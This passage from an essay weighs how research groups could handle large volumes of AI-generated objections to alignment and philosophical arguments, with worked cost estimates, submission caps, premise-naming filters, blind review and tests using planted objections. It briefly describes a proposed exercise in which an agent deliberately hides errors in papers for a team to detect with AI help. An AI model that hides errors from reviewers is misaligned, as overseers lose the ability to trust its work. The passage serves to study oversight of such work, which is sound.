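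If a curious student with no financial interest generated the same thousand objections, the condition about producers would seem even less likely to apply, and Miller's conditions would depend on what counts as a fair risk and a legitimate process. But at five hours each, the objections would still take 5,000 hours to review, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they don't imply that the student's objections are harmless. The damage comes from the number of objections, which isn't part of any of the criteria.

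Biddle and Leuschner say that incompetent dissent from Einstein's theory that simultaneity is relative would be bad science but wouldn't hold up research, because no one would force physicists to respond to it. AI objections that take little effort to produce are similarly harmless if researchers are free to ignore them. A journal or laboratory could therefore limit how many objections each person submits, regardless of their content. This avoids much of the danger of targeting dissent, because the limit applies equally to people who defend the consensus. It would still exclude some good objections, and people with several accounts could evade it.

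AI makes it very easy to commit the fault in Miller's ladybug example, since a user can open new sessions until the AI rejects a claim and then publish only that session. Readers can object to this procedure even if they find nothing wrong with the resulting argument.

### Filters that a research group could use

A group could start by requiring every AI objection to name the premise it rejects and explain what is wrong with it. Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest requiring agents to point out the important decisions in their work, but they don't report a trial of this. Suppose that, in the first example, reviewers could spend half an hour on each stated premise and discard half of the unsound objections without losing any sound ones. They would then spend about 254 hours for each sound objection accepted, down from 417. But if reviewers would have rejected the discarded objections anyway,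 the group would still accept 9.8 unsound objections, so review would take less time but be no more trustworthy.

The same problem arises when a group asks another developer's model to reply to each objection. If the replies expose half of the mistakes that would have fooled the reviewers, the share of accepted objections that are sound rises from 11 to 20 percent. If they expose only mistakes that the reviewers would have noticed anyway, the share stays at 11 percent, or might even fall, because a persuasive reply can also defeat a sound objection. Models from different companies often share mistakes, which isn't encouraging, but the benefit depends on whether the replying model catches the mistakes that people miss.

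Blind review, in which reviewers don't know whether a person or an AI wrote an objection, could keep them from discounting it because of its source. In the experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, senior members of a group seemed to discount a junior colleague's objections when an AI posted them. Hiding the source might have made them pay attention, but the experiment didn't test this. Blind review also has a drawback, because reviewers who know that an AI wrote an argument can look for the errors AI systems tend to make. As a compromise, reviewers could write down a verdict before they learn who wrote the objection, then revise it afterward. The revisions would also show how much the source had influenced them.

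A group that tries any of these filters could test it by mixing objections already known to be sound or unsound with the new ones and counting how many of each the reviewers accept. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for whole collections of papers, in which one team has an agent hide errors and another team tries to find them with AI help. Reviewing 100 planted unsound objections would take 500 hours, as much as the entire first example. If reviewers mistakenly accept 10 percent of unsound objections, a test of that size would usually measure the rate only to within about 6 percentage points either way.

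Suitable objections to plant are also hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't, or research finished after the model's training cutoff. Objections that misstate a theorem would suit the first method. They would show how often reviewers miss errors that specialists recognize, but not how often reviewers miss errors that specialists also make.

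There are few tests on conceptual arguments themselves. Carlsmith's opinion that the models of 2025 were decent at philosophy comes from his own use of them. The experiments in which AI agents improved the behavior of small models scored the results with benchmarks, and the comparison of human and AI essays on public debates measured the variety of the arguments, not their quality. We can't estimate from this evidence what share of a model's objections to an alignment argument are sound, or how often specialists can tell.

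If a field reserves a fixed share of its effort for minority approaches, it relies less on judging each objection correctly. Researchers have tried this mostly in simulations. In a simulation by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, a very small share was enough, but the agents could measure how well each method worked, which researchers can't do when no experiment can settle the question.

In a conceptual field, reserving a fixed share of research time for reviewing objections mainly limits how much time a group can lose. Twenty researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year have 40,000 hours in total, and 5 percent of that is enough for 400 reviews. At the acceptance rates from the first example, reviewers would accept about five sound objections and 39 unsound ones a year. The group could treat all 44 as proposals for further work instead of as conclusions, and decide in advance how long to spend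 on each before dropping it.
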